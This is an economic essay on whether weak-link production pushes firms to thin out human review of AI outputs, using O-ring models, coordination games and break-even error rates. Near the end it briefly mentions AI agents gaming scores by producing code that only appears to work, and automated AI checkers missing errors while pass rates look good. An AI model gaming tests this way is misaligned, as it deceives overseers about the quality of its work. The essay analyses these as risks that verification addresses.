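# Whether weak-link production economics push firms to thin out human review of AI outputs

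## Weak-link production and what it means to check AI work

In weak-link production, the steps depend on one another, so one poor step lowers the value of all the others. Restaurant meals work this way, and so does most software. Economists took up the idea in the 1990s to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Firms now hand a growing share of their work to AI systems, which are fast and sometimes wrong, and the same idea bears on each firm's decision about how much of the output a person should check before anyone relies on it.

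Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI already writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also quote Anthropic's prediction that if staff cannot review code as fast as its model produces it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". A firm in that position could hire more reviewers, slow down, or check less. It is unclear whether weak-link economics push it towards checking less, because the same economics make mistakes more expensive.

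### The O-ring function

The standard model of weak-link production comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind of part destroyed it. Kremer also mentions garments with slight flaws, which sell at half price. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the newsletter writer aleximas gives more everyday examples, such as a cook who gets through most of a recipe or a drummer who usually keeps time.

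In the model a product requires n tasks, and each task has a quality q between 0 and 1. Kremer defines q as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when a given worker does that task. If we leave out capital and a scale factor, expected output is proportional to

q1 × q2 × ... × qn

Suppose a product takes ten steps, and each step either goes right or ruins the product. If every step goes right 99% of the time, the product is sound about 90% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). At 95% per step, it is sound only 60% of the time. Adding steps also lowers the success rate, and fifty steps at 99% gives about the same result as ten steps at 95%.

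A q of 0.95 can also describe a worker who never ruins a product but always takes 5% off its value. Kremer's firms care only about averages, so to them this worker is interchangeable with one who ruins one product in twenty. A reviewer would see the first worker's 5% loss in every item, but would find nothing wrong in nineteen out of twenty of the second worker's items, which makes it tempting to stop checking.

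In this function, improving one step is worth more when the other steps are good, a property economists call complementarity. In a ten-step process, raising one step's success rate from 95% to 99% adds 3.7 percentage points to the chance of a sound product if the other nine steps are at 99%, but only 2.5 points if they are at 95%. The same applies to a check that improves a step. Conversely, Kremer calculates that halving quality in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts both output and the payoff to doing the remaining tasks well by 75%.

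The multiplicative form assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. It also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. This seems doubtful when a single AI model does several steps in a row, since it may misread the assignment once and carry the misreading through all of them. Gans and Goldfarb nonetheless apply the form in *O-Ring Automation* to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks, and it remains the usual starting point.

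### A milder version

In plenty of work, a weak step does less damage than multiplying the steps together would imply. Growth economists tend to use a less strict form, in which the steps are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can make up for less of one input with more of another. When it is below one, making up the difference is hard.

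Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, brought this form to the question of why countries differ in income. His example is a sock factory. Knowing how to make socks is of little use if the factory cannot get spare parts, thread or steady electricity. In the 2010 draft of the paper, Jones writes output as a "power mean" of the inputs z:

Y = (average of z^η)^(1/η), where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − η)

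When η is 1, output is the ordinary average of the inputs. As η falls, the smallest inputs get more weight, and in the limit output equals the smallest input, which is the pure weak-link case.

In a process with ten steps, nine perfect and one at half quality, Kremer's rule multiplies the qualities of the steps and gives an output of 0.50. A power mean with an elasticity of 0.3 gives about 0.86, and the ordinary average gives 0.95. The bad step therefore lowers output by about 14% under the power mean, compared with 50% under Kremer's rule. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, but their power mean is still 0.95, so under the power mean a long process is no more fragile than a short one with equally good steps. Under both rules, a single step at zero brings output to zero.

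The 0.3 figure is Jones and Tonetti's (2026) baseline for the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They support it with estimates of how easily firms swap capital for labour, which mostly run from 0.3 to 0.7 and which they argue set an upper limit for substitution between tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen. This is decent evidence about whole economies, but it tells us very little about whether the steps inside one firm's workflow are weak links. Some surely aren't, since a market report with one clumsy paragraph keeps most of its value.

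Kremer's q measures how well someone does a task, whereas the growth models mainly track how much of each task gets done. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarcest task limits it. A task can therefore be a weak link because it is done badly or because it is done slowly. Human review helps fix work done badly, but it is often slow enough to be a weak link itself.

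### What counts as checking

Human review here means that a person examines AI output before it is used and has the power to reject or correct it. Reading the logs a week later does not count, nor does signing off on output without that power. A checkpoint is a place in a workflow where a person reviews output before the next step begins. Firms can put a checkpoint after every step, or let the AI run through several steps and review only the last output. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call the second arrangement an AI chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*.

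In a variant of Kremer's model, work passes through stages, and workers can spot a defective item before wasting more effort on it. The earlier they catch the defect, the more work they save. In his example of Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepares the canvas, another paints most of the figure, and Rembrandt adds the face and hands only if the rest is acceptable. The best workers end up at the last stages because a mistake there destroys more of the work already put into the item.

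Verification cost is the time and skill needed to find out whether an output is right. It need not fall when the cost of producing the output falls. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives separate formulas for the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it, and counts a task as verifiable only if the cost of verifying it fits within a budget. A task may therefore be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Liability rules and insurance can change the budget.

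Finding out whether an AI system is good enough to run with less checking also takes expert time, and can take a lot of it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies a firm that wants to certify, before deployment, that its system's released answers meet a quality standard. The paper shows that the number of expert evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the quality margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many. A system that barely meets the standard therefore needs many more evaluations than one that meets it easily, and it is also the system a firm would most want to examine.

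An escaped defect is an error that passes review and reaches the user or the next process. Review is mainly for reducing escaped defects, though reviewers also learn how the product works.

### Three ways review can thin out

The simplest way to thin out human review is to review fewer outputs. This lowers review coverage, the share of outputs that get at least one human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that coverage of proposed code changes fell from 89% to 68% at a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI.

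Review coverage can also hold steady while reviewers pay less attention to each item. Bodkin and colleagues found that, in open-source AI projects, about 80% of changes with no detected AI authorship still got a human review, the same as in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half. Comments are a crude measure of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

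Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error, people review 90% of outputs, and they catch 80% of the errors in what they review. Then 2.8% of outputs go out with an error. That figure rises to 6.4% if people review half as many outputs, or if they review the same number but catch half as many of the errors. A count of reviews would show only the first change.

The third way is to replace human reviewers with software, usually another AI model. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the software caught everything the person used to catch, the number of escaped defects would not change. But a high pass rate from an automated checker does not show that it catches everything a person would. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* notes that pass rates and quality as judged by human experts need not improve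 together.

The three can happen together or separately, and review can increase on one measure while it decreases on another. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written changes got no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

### Why weak links pull both ways

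Suppose an AI system does all ten steps of the earlier ten-step product, gets each step right 99% of the time, and produces 100 drafts a day. About 90 will be sound and 10 faulty. One person can review and correct 20 drafts a day. If the firm requires review of every draft, it ships 20 good drafts a day, compared with about 90 good and 10 bad if it drops the review. Requiring review therefore prevents about 10 bad drafts a day but reduces the number of good drafts shipped by about 70.

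Weak-link production gives firms a reason to keep human review and a reason to cut it. If a draft takes ten steps and each is right 99% of the time, about one draft in ten is still faulty. At 95% per step, a firm producing 100 drafts a day would ship about 40 bad ones without review. But the whole line can move only as fast as its slowest required step, which is now the human reviewer. Most firms would drop the reviewer for product descriptions on a shopping site, but they should keep one for drug doses.

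In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) sees a similar tension in the economy as a whole, where weak links slow the gains from AI but also mean that damage to a single link can do great harm. In slides for a talk of the same title, Jones lists quality control among the tasks where failure can be very harmful, and adds that bottlenecks earn high returns because they are scarce. If reviewers are the bottleneck, their time becomes more expensive. A firm might respond by training more reviewers or by finding ways to need fewer.

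### Three questions that are easy to run together

It is tempting to go straight from "firms are checking less" to "weak links made them do it" to "this is dangerous". Each of these needs its own evidence:

1. Is human review of AI output falling?
2. If so, is weak-link production the cause?
3. Does the fall do harm?

Records and surveys can partly show whether human review is falling. Software projects log who approved what and when, so most of the good data is about code. A lawyer who closely reads an AI-drafted contract leaves much less of a record. The answer also depends on whether "falling" means that people review a smaller share of outputs or do less review in total. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes roughly tripled, so people did more reviewing overall even as they covered a smaller share.

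The second is the hardest. A formal model can show that a cost-minimising firm would drop checks because its steps are linked, but that only shows the mechanism is possible, and a different model may show the same firm adding checks. There are also more ordinary explanations. A firm that triples its output of unrelated items will overwhelm its reviewers even if it has no weak links. Managers may have set output targets, as they did at He and colleagues' company. The AI may have become more reliable, or people may overestimate its reliability, which is called over-trust. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare workflows that differ in little besides how much their steps depend on one another, or run an experiment that varies the dependence directly.

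Evidence on harm can come from experiments that plant errors in AI output and count the ones people catch, and from studies that trace how far uncaught errors spread. Court cases and insurance decisions show what particular failures cost, but they rarely show how many unchecked outputs turned out fine. Firms' existing measures are often too coarse. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such figures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. A firm's own figures also would not count losses that fall on its customers, so less review could be profitable for the firm and still be bad for everyone else.

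## Models in which linking steps makes each check worth more

Linking steps into what Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain lets a firm skip some checks. But under Kremer's multiplicative production function, the firm also has a reason to check more, because catching a mistake can save the whole product instead of one piece of it.

### The value of one check

Let V be the value of a sound product, and suppose a check raises one step's success rate from a to b. Expected output is V times the success rates of all the steps, so the check adds

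V × (b − a) × (the product of the other steps' success rates)

Suppose a product worth $1,000 requires ten steps, and a check raises the tenth step's chance of success from 95% to 99%. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the check is worth about $37. If they each succeed 90% of the time, it is worth about $15, because the product will probably fail at another step. A check that costs $25 is therefore profitable only in the first case.

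Now suppose the firm makes ten unrelated items worth $100 each, such as product descriptions for a shopping site. The same check on one of them is worth $4. Linking the steps raises that to $37, or to $15 if the other steps are fairly unreliable. Linking makes the check worth less than $4 only if the other steps each succeed less than about 77% of the time. This is a strong argument that linked production should protect human review, and some industries do work this way. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, discuss chip factories, where a thousand steps have to go right and managers think hard about each one. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips would work.

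However, the value of a check also depends on how often the AI gets that particular step wrong. Lifting a step from 95% to 99% means catching 80% of its errors. If the AI already gets the step right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lifts it only to 99.8%, which is worth about $7. So better AI at the other steps makes this check more valuable, while better AI at this step makes it less valuable. When one model does all ten steps, both happen at once:

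| Success rate of every step before the check | Chance that the other nine are right | Value of checking one step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | $21 |
| 90% | 39% | $31 |
| 95% | 63% | $25 |
| 99% | 91% | $7 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $0.79 |

The value of a check peaks when the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, which means a ten-step product contains one error on average. Without review, a firm at that level would ship an error-free product only about a third of the time, so most firms that rely on AI for a ten-step product are presumably past the peak. For them, each improvement in the model makes a check less valuable. Once the error rate falls below the break-even rate, a check no longer covers its cost, though linking steps delays that point.

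The complementarity is also between checks on *different* steps. A second reviewer on the same step who catches 80% of what the first missed adds only about $7 to the first reviewer's $37. In practice, the second reviewer may add even less, or do harm. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that assigning more people to the same task can make a system less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others.

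A single reviewer at the end of the process is also an alternative to checking every step. If each step is 95% reliable, ten separate checks that each catch 80% of errors add about $306 in total. One final reviewer who caught and repaired 80% of the faulty products would add about $321, probably at a much lower cost. That catch rate may be unrealistic, because an error made in step three can be hard to find in the finished product. But in the model, reliability is valuable whether or not it comes from having a person check every step.

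Managers seem to agree that harder work needs more oversight, but only slightly more. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) gave managers scenarios with simpler or more complex tasks and asked how important it was for a person to judge the AI's output critically. On a scale from 1 to 5, the more complex scenario raised the rating by about 0.15 points, from an average of 4.32. Complex tasks aren't necessarily linked ones, and rating oversight as important didn't commit managers to providing it.

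### Where the freed time goes

Even a worthwhile check takes someone's time. AI could free up that time by taking over other work. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks, which they call the "focus" mechanism. They find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. For the same reason, they argue that indices that add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people AI displaces.

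Applying this to review is an inference, though a natural one. Suppose an analyst spends two hours a day on each of four tasks, one of which is checking figures. If AI takes over two of the others and the analyst splits the freed time evenly between the two left, checking gets four hours instead of two, so automation makes human review more thorough.

Some field evidence supports the focus mechanism. Supermarket cashiers normally scan purchases and collect payment, and when they scan faster, they take longer over the payments. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment that rotated cashiers between this job and a redesigned one. Automating one task raised the effort they put into the other. But cashiers have customers waiting and anyone can see how fast they scan, whereas it is much harder to see how closely someone is reading a contract.

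The freed time may also go elsewhere. Benzell objects that the worker could take it as leisure. He also points out that some abilities don't transfer. If height stopped mattering in basketball, tall players couldn't trade their height for agility. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, studies workers who put extra time into tasks they enjoy. An hourly contract can set a minimum time for each task, but it can't stop workers from spending more on the pleasant ones. In Gans's model, this gives firms another motive to automate enjoyable tasks, which is to limit the time people spend on them. Most people would probably rather write than check, and if so, some of the time AI saves won't go to review.

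The checking time each report gets also depends on the volume of work. If the analyst's daily output triples, as the number of code changes did at the company He and colleagues studied, each report gets a third less checking time than before, even though total checking time has doubled to four hours.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task can change the payoff to automating the others, so a firm may have to adopt several machines together or none, even if the technology improves smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related tasks, so workers keep doing some automatable tasks for the practice. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds much more.

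Bundling could be bad for human review. If a machine can do both the drafting and the checking, a firm might go straight from automating neither to automating both, without a period in which people check machine drafts. And if people learn to check drafts by writing them, a firm that automates only the writing may end up with worse reviewers. Neither paper makes these claims about review, but the claims follow fairly directly from the papers' mechanisms.

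### What scarce reviewers earn

Economists who work with the milder, growth-model version of weak links also expect the remaining human tasks to become more valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task's share of total income depends on how much of it gets done relative to total output. At their baseline elasticity of 0.3, the share is proportional to

(task output ÷ total output)^(−7/3)

Because the exponent is negative, scarcer tasks receive a larger share of income. If a task's output doubles relative to the total, its share falls by about 80%.

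Suppose human review earns 10% of the income in a process, and AI doubles the output of every other task while the amount of review stays the same. Total output then rises by 73%, and review's share of income rises to about 36%. Even with unlimited amounts of everything else, total output would reach only about 2.7 times the original level. In a talk that Balsinde summarises in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the two economists gave an economy-wide example in which infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%.

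So reviewers should be well paid, at least for a while. But high wages also give firms a reason to replace them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task as soon as a dollar spent on machines gets more of it done than a dollar spent on labour, so higher wages for reviewers would lead firms to automate review sooner. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automate next tend to have above-average labour costs, as scarce review would.

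History gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. It would be odd if review were exempt from this trend. However, the estimate relies on an AI tool to classify which tasks were automated in which year.

However, a machine reviewer may catch fewer errors than the firm believes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if the AI that checks the work shares the weaknesses of the AI that did it, the firm's measured verification rate can look stable while actual quality falls. In the ten-step example, suppose the firm believes its automated checker catches 80% of the errors in a 95% step, but the checker catches only 20%. The firm expects $37 of value per product but gets about $9.

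### When nobody checks because nobody else does

Complementarity makes each check more valuable when the rest of the process is good, so a firm whose other steps are bad gains less from each check and can get stuck with too little review.

In the earlier example of the $1,000 product, all ten steps are at 95%, and a check at any step lifts that step to 99%. If each check costs $30, introducing just one doesn't pay, because it adds only $25. Introducing all ten does pay, because together they add $306 and cost $300. A manager who assessed the checks one at a time would therefore reject every one, but would keep them if all ten were already in place, since dropping one would save $30 and lose about $37.

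One manager can solve this problem with a spreadsheet, but it is harder when the steps belong to different teams. Suppose ten teams each own one step, each gains $100 if the product is sound, and each can pay for a check that raises its step's chance of being correct from 90% to 99%. A team's check adds about $8.20 to its expected gain if the other nine teams also check, but only about $3.50 if none of them do.

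For any cost between those two figures, everyone checking and nobody checking are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. At a cost of $5, each team ends up with about $85 if everyone checks and about $35 if nobody does. All ten teams prefer that everyone checks, but if nobody else does, a team that starts checking spends $5 to gain $3.50.

If a check costs more than $8.20, no team will check, whatever the others do, because each team pays the full cost of its own check and receives only a tenth of the benefit. Yet all ten teams would be better off if everyone checked, as long as a check cost less than about $56. A single owner of the whole product would receive all of the benefit, and so would order checks in this price range.

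Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modeled this kind of problem for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in itself, but not from those in bags transferred from other airlines. In their two-airline example, an unscreened airline has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb, a dangerous bag has a 20% chance of reaching the other airline, an explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. Screening saves an airline 100 on average if the other airline also screens, which justifies the cost, but only 80 if the other doesn't, because the plane may blow up anyway. Each airline loses 95 when both screen and can expect to lose 280 when neither does. With ten airlines and otherwise the same numbers, all airlines screening and none screening are both stable outcomes if screening costs between about 82 and 100.

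They also consider computer networks, where one infected machine can compromise all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. With ten computers and the same numbers, an owner acting alone would pay for protection only if it cost less than about 13. That figure approaches zero as the network grows. An unchecked AI error in a report for one client is more like the bomb, while one in a software library that hundreds of teams use is more like the infected machine. If this comparison holds, the incentive to check alone is weakest where errors can spread furthest.

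In other cases, one party's protection reduces everyone else's need for it. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, where you have little reason to get a flu jab if everyone around you has had one. The same is true of checks that catch the same errors. A team may relax if it expects a careful reviewer downstream, or check more closely if it expects nobody else to look. Whether one team's neglect spreads to the others therefore depends on whether their checks cover different errors or the same ones, and real workflows often include both kinds.

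### The pure weakest-link game

In the extreme case, a system is only as reliable as its worst part. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares this case with one in which everyone's effort adds up. If efforts add up, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by trying harder than the least careful member, so each matches the others up to the level they would want for themselves. Any common level of effort is then stable, from zero up to a maximum set by the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If people differ in their costs, adding more of them tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, since the group is more likely to include someone with a high cost of effort.

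If the ten teams faced this rule, a check would be worth $9 to a team if all the others checked and nothing if even one didn't. Everyone checking and no one checking would both be stable at any cost up to $9. But in Varian's model, when everyone has the same costs and benefits, the best stable outcome is also the best outcome for the group, so the only problem is reaching it. Kremer's multiplication gives a lone team more reason to check than the pure weakest-link rule does, but it also leaves more room for free-riding, because one team's check helps the other nine even if they don't check.

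Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested in the laboratory whether people reach the outcome that everyone prefers. In their game, now called the minimum-effort game, each player chooses a level of effort, pays for it, and earns more when the lowest effort in the group is higher. Large groups consistently failed to coordinate on high effort, although doing so would have earned every player more.

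The usual explanation is that players are unsure what the others will do. Suppose a team believes that each of the other nine teams is 90% likely to check. The chance that all nine check is 39%, so under the weakest-link rule the team's own $5 check brings in $3.50 on average. With a single partner who is 90% likely to check, the same check brings in $8.10. In later experiments, groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six, which fits this explanation.

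Economists disagree about how common this failure is outside the laboratory, and some who have re-examined the experiments think it is the exception. The basic game is harsher than most workplaces. It pays everyone by the group's result and makes each person depend on everyone else, whereas an employee usually depends on a few colleagues and has a boss. None of the experiments involved reviewing AI output. They make it plausible that ten teams could all stop checking even though each would prefer that they all checked, but they don't show how often this happens.

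### Getting everyone to check

Persuading some of the teams can be enough. In the ten-team example with a $5 check, a team will check if at least four others do, so if four teams commit to checking, the remaining six will follow out of self-interest. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that can tip everyone else the minimum critical coalition, and show that no other coalition can do it more cheaply. An industry body can play a similar role. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. The equivalent for AI work would be a client that accepts only deliveries with a named human reviewer at each step.

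Within a firm, the employer can also use pay and discipline to deter shirking. Rauh (2018) develops an O-ring theory of the firm in which colleagues' efforts can't conceal a worker's shirking. If customers send back pins without points, the manager knows which worker was responsible. If a restaurant meal goes wrong, the manager may not know whether to blame the food or the service, but can penalise the whole team, so a worker who shirks still faces certain punishment. Discipline works less well if most AI errors are discovered months later or never. It works even less well across separate companies, which can't discipline one another. Neglect of this kind therefore seems more likely between suppliers, or among volunteers on an open-source project, than among teams that answer to the same manager.

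The order of work matters too. Varian shows that if the parties to a weakest-link system act one after another, and each can see what the previous one did, the only stable outcome is the best one. Much AI-assisted work passes from one team to the next, so this should help, but only if each team can see how carefully the previous one checked. A team that receives a code change approved without any written comment can't tell whether the approver read it closely or just clicked the button.

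## When skipping a check pays, and for whom

A manager who can order every check still has to decide which ones are worth their cost. Factories faced this decision long before AI, and in the 1980s the American statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised a simple rule for it. Suppose it costs $1 to test a component, and $50 to find and replace a faulty one after it has gone into a machine. At these costs, Deming's rule is to test every component if more than one in fifty (2%) is faulty, and none if fewer are. Testing half of them is never the best choice, because the average test either saves money or loses it.

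The rule assumes that the firm knows the fault rate, that the rate is steady, and that a test catches every fault. These assumptions often don't hold for AI output. A firm may not know how often its AI gets a new kind of task wrong, and a reviewer can read a draft for ten minutes and still miss a wrong figure.

### The break-even error rate

The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, replaces the perfect test with a search. A worker receives an AI draft that contains an error with probability q and looks for it for a chosen number of minutes. Three quantities determine how long the worker should look:

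- κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error the worker finds.
- c is the time it costs someone later to deal with an error that escapes.

Catching an error saves c − R minutes. During the first minute of looking, the worker finds an existing error with a probability of roughly 1/κ, so that minute saves about q × (c − R)/κ minutes on average. Looking is worthwhile only if this is more than the one minute it takes, which gives the break-even error rate:

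q† = κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs less often than that, the worker should use its drafts unchecked.

Above the break-even rate, the worker should check until the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%. Each minute of checking makes a remaining error less likely, so the next minute is worth less. Reaching that point takes about 12 minutes with an AI that errs 10% of the time and about 4 minutes with one that errs 2% of the time. The better model saves about 8 minutes of checking, but 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases because the worker stops sooner. Quality improves only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85%.

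To reduce escapes before then, a firm has to make errors easier to find. If sources and tests let the worker find an error in 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the escape rate halves too. This may be the model's most useful practical lesson, since firms tend to choose AI tools by accuracy.

The exact result depends on how people search. Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that a worker who hasn't found it yet is as likely to find it in the next minute as in the first. Under other search patterns, the escape rate drifts as the model improves. If the worker stops at the first error instead of reading on for a fixed time, slightly more errors escape with a better model, in 0.84% of drafts at a 2% error rate compared with 0.60% at a 30% error rate. The claim that people check good drafts less seems much safer than the claim that escapes stay exactly constant. The AI reviewers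 in Lijo's own experiment mostly checked everything or nothing, which is closer to Deming.

### What over-trust costs

A worker who overestimates the AI will stop checking too early. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts and the worker believes it errs in 1%. The worker checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but once someone has dealt with the extra errors, the average draft has taken 33.5 minutes more in total.

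For a worker who thinks the AI is m times more reliable than it is, Lijo gives the loss as

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

as long as the worker still checks a little. Too little trust is cheaper. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times *less* reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes per draft to needless checking. Over-trust also does less damage as models approach the break-even rate. If the AI errs 2% of the time, a worker who never checks loses only about 2.5 minutes per draft compared with one who checks optimally.

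### Proving that a check is unnecessary

Before a firm stops checking, it needs evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. If an auditor examines k drafts and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. Lijo calculates that 352 error-free drafts would be enough in the example. If an escaped error lost the firm 6,000 minutes instead of 600, it would need about 3,600.

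Good models will often fail this test. A model with an error rate of 0.5% is safe to leave unchecked at these stakes, but it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The firm could allow a few errors in a larger sample, but that would require more audits. It would presumably also have to repeat the test for each new model or kind of task. A firm that stops checking after a few dozen good drafts may be right to do so, but it doesn't yet have enough evidence to know.

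### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's worker counts the whole cost of an escaped error, whoever pays it. Firms often pay only part of it, because a wrong figure in a report may cost the client far more than the firm that wrote it. The following extension isn't in Lijo's paper. If the firm pays a share φ of the later cost, and all of the cost of checking and repair, its break-even rate becomes

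κ/(φc − R)

With φ = 1/4 and the same numbers as before, this is 5/(150 − 10), or about 3.6%. The table compares a firm that pays the whole loss with one that pays a quarter.

| AI error rate | Checking time, firm pays all | Escapes, firm pays all | Checking time, firm pays a quarter | Escapes, firm pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 5.1 min | 3.6% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 1.7 min | 3.6% |
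| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | none | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

At a 2% error rate, the firm that bears all the damage from errors checks every draft, and the firm that bears a quarter of it checks none. An unchecked draft causes 12 minutes of damage on average, of which the second firm bears 3 and other people bear 9. Checking each draft for 4.3 minutes would reduce the total loss, including the reviewer's time, to about 9.5 minutes, saving society 2.5 minutes per draft. But the second firm's own loss would rise from 3 minutes to almost 6, so skipping the check is in its own interest.

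Between error rates of 0.85% and 3.6%, skipping the check pays for the firm but not for society. As a model steadily improves, the firm will stop checking when the error rate falls to 3.6%. The harm from stopping will then shrink until the rate falls to 0.85%, below which skipping benefits society too. The length of this harmful period depends on how fast models improve at the task. Higher stakes lower both limits, so the period starts and ends later.

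A firm that pays a quarter of the loss from an error spends as long checking as one that pays all of it but believes the AI is 4.2 times more reliable than it is, so records of checking time can't distinguish partial responsibility from over-trust. Better information about error rates would help the firm that over-trusts its AI, but wouldn't change the behaviour of the firm that pays a quarter. Paying a smaller share also makes it easier for a firm to convince itself that a check is unnecessary, since it needs only 83 audits that find no errors to show that the error rate is below 3.6%.

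### How the other steps change the rule

So far c has been a fixed number. In weak-link production it depends on the other steps, because an error can only spoil a product that would otherwise have been sound. A second extension, which again goes beyond Lijo, is to multiply c by the chance Q that all the other steps are right:

break-even rate = κ/(cQ − R)

Suppose a product takes ten steps and 600 minutes are lost if it fails. The break-even error rate for the tenth step is about 0.9% if the other nine are each right 99% of the time, 1.4% if they are right 95% of the time, and 2.2% if they are right 90% of the time. A step with a 2% error rate is therefore worth checking in the first two cases but not in the third. The threshold reflects the complementarity between good steps, since getting one step right matters more when the others are likely to be right.

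If the ten steps were separate items worth 60 minutes each, the break-even rate for each would be 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. Linking them lowers the rate to between 0.9% and 2.2% in the examples above, which is again a reason to check more.

Lijo's result about escapes also holds. If a reviewer checks every step by this rule, each step still ends up wrong about 0.92% of the time and the finished product is sound about 91% of the time. Both figures are the same whether the AI's error rate per step is 2% or 10%. Better AI speeds up production but doesn't make the product more reliable until that rate falls below 0.92% and the checks stop.

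Weak links can raise the break-even rate by making reviewers scarce. If every minute of review also holds up two minutes of other people's work, checking costs three times as much. In Lijo's original example, this would raise the break-even rate from 0.85% to about 2.5%, and the firm would not check a model with a 2% error rate. But in the ten-step example, reviewers' time would have to become several times more expensive to cancel the effect of linking. Whether a firm reaches that point depends on how much review delays other work and whether the firm can hire more reviewers.

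### Firms that leave the checking to others

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a broader reason why firms may check too little. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, many firms deploy AI systems and each chooses how much effort to put into verification. One firm's effort helps the others, because it produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that they can use. A firm keeps increasing its effort until

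cost of a little more effort = ϑ × social loss that the extra effort prevents

where ϑ is the share of the social loss that the firm has to bear. A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ to 1. Since extra effort gets steadily more expensive, any smaller share leads to less verification, and as ϑ approaches zero the effort disappears.

Suppose the cost of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, and each unit of effort prevents the same loss. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss then makes a quarter of the socially best effort. It checks less but doesn't stop checking, unlike the firm in the earlier example with 2% errors. Making firms fully liable for their own errors might still leave some shortfall in effort, because they still wouldn't be paid for the useful tools and knowledge they give away.

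This result doesn't depend on weak links, and the formula would be the same if every AI output were a separate product. Elsewhere, the paper combines human oversight and AI work in a Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one. If the two have equal weight, four times as much verified AI work doubles effective labour even with no additional oversight. There is no ceiling like the one Jones and Tonetti find at an elasticity of 0.3. Oversight is still a bottleneck in the paper, but mainly because only verified AI work counts as productive.

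Firms can also buy too much verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for checks that stop an AI agent from chasing a misleading score. In software, for example, hidden tests make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only appears to work. If firms share no common risk, the owners buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make society better off. If they do share a risk, verification also makes losses less likely. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification then raises welfare, even when adding verification on top of existing capacity wouldn't.

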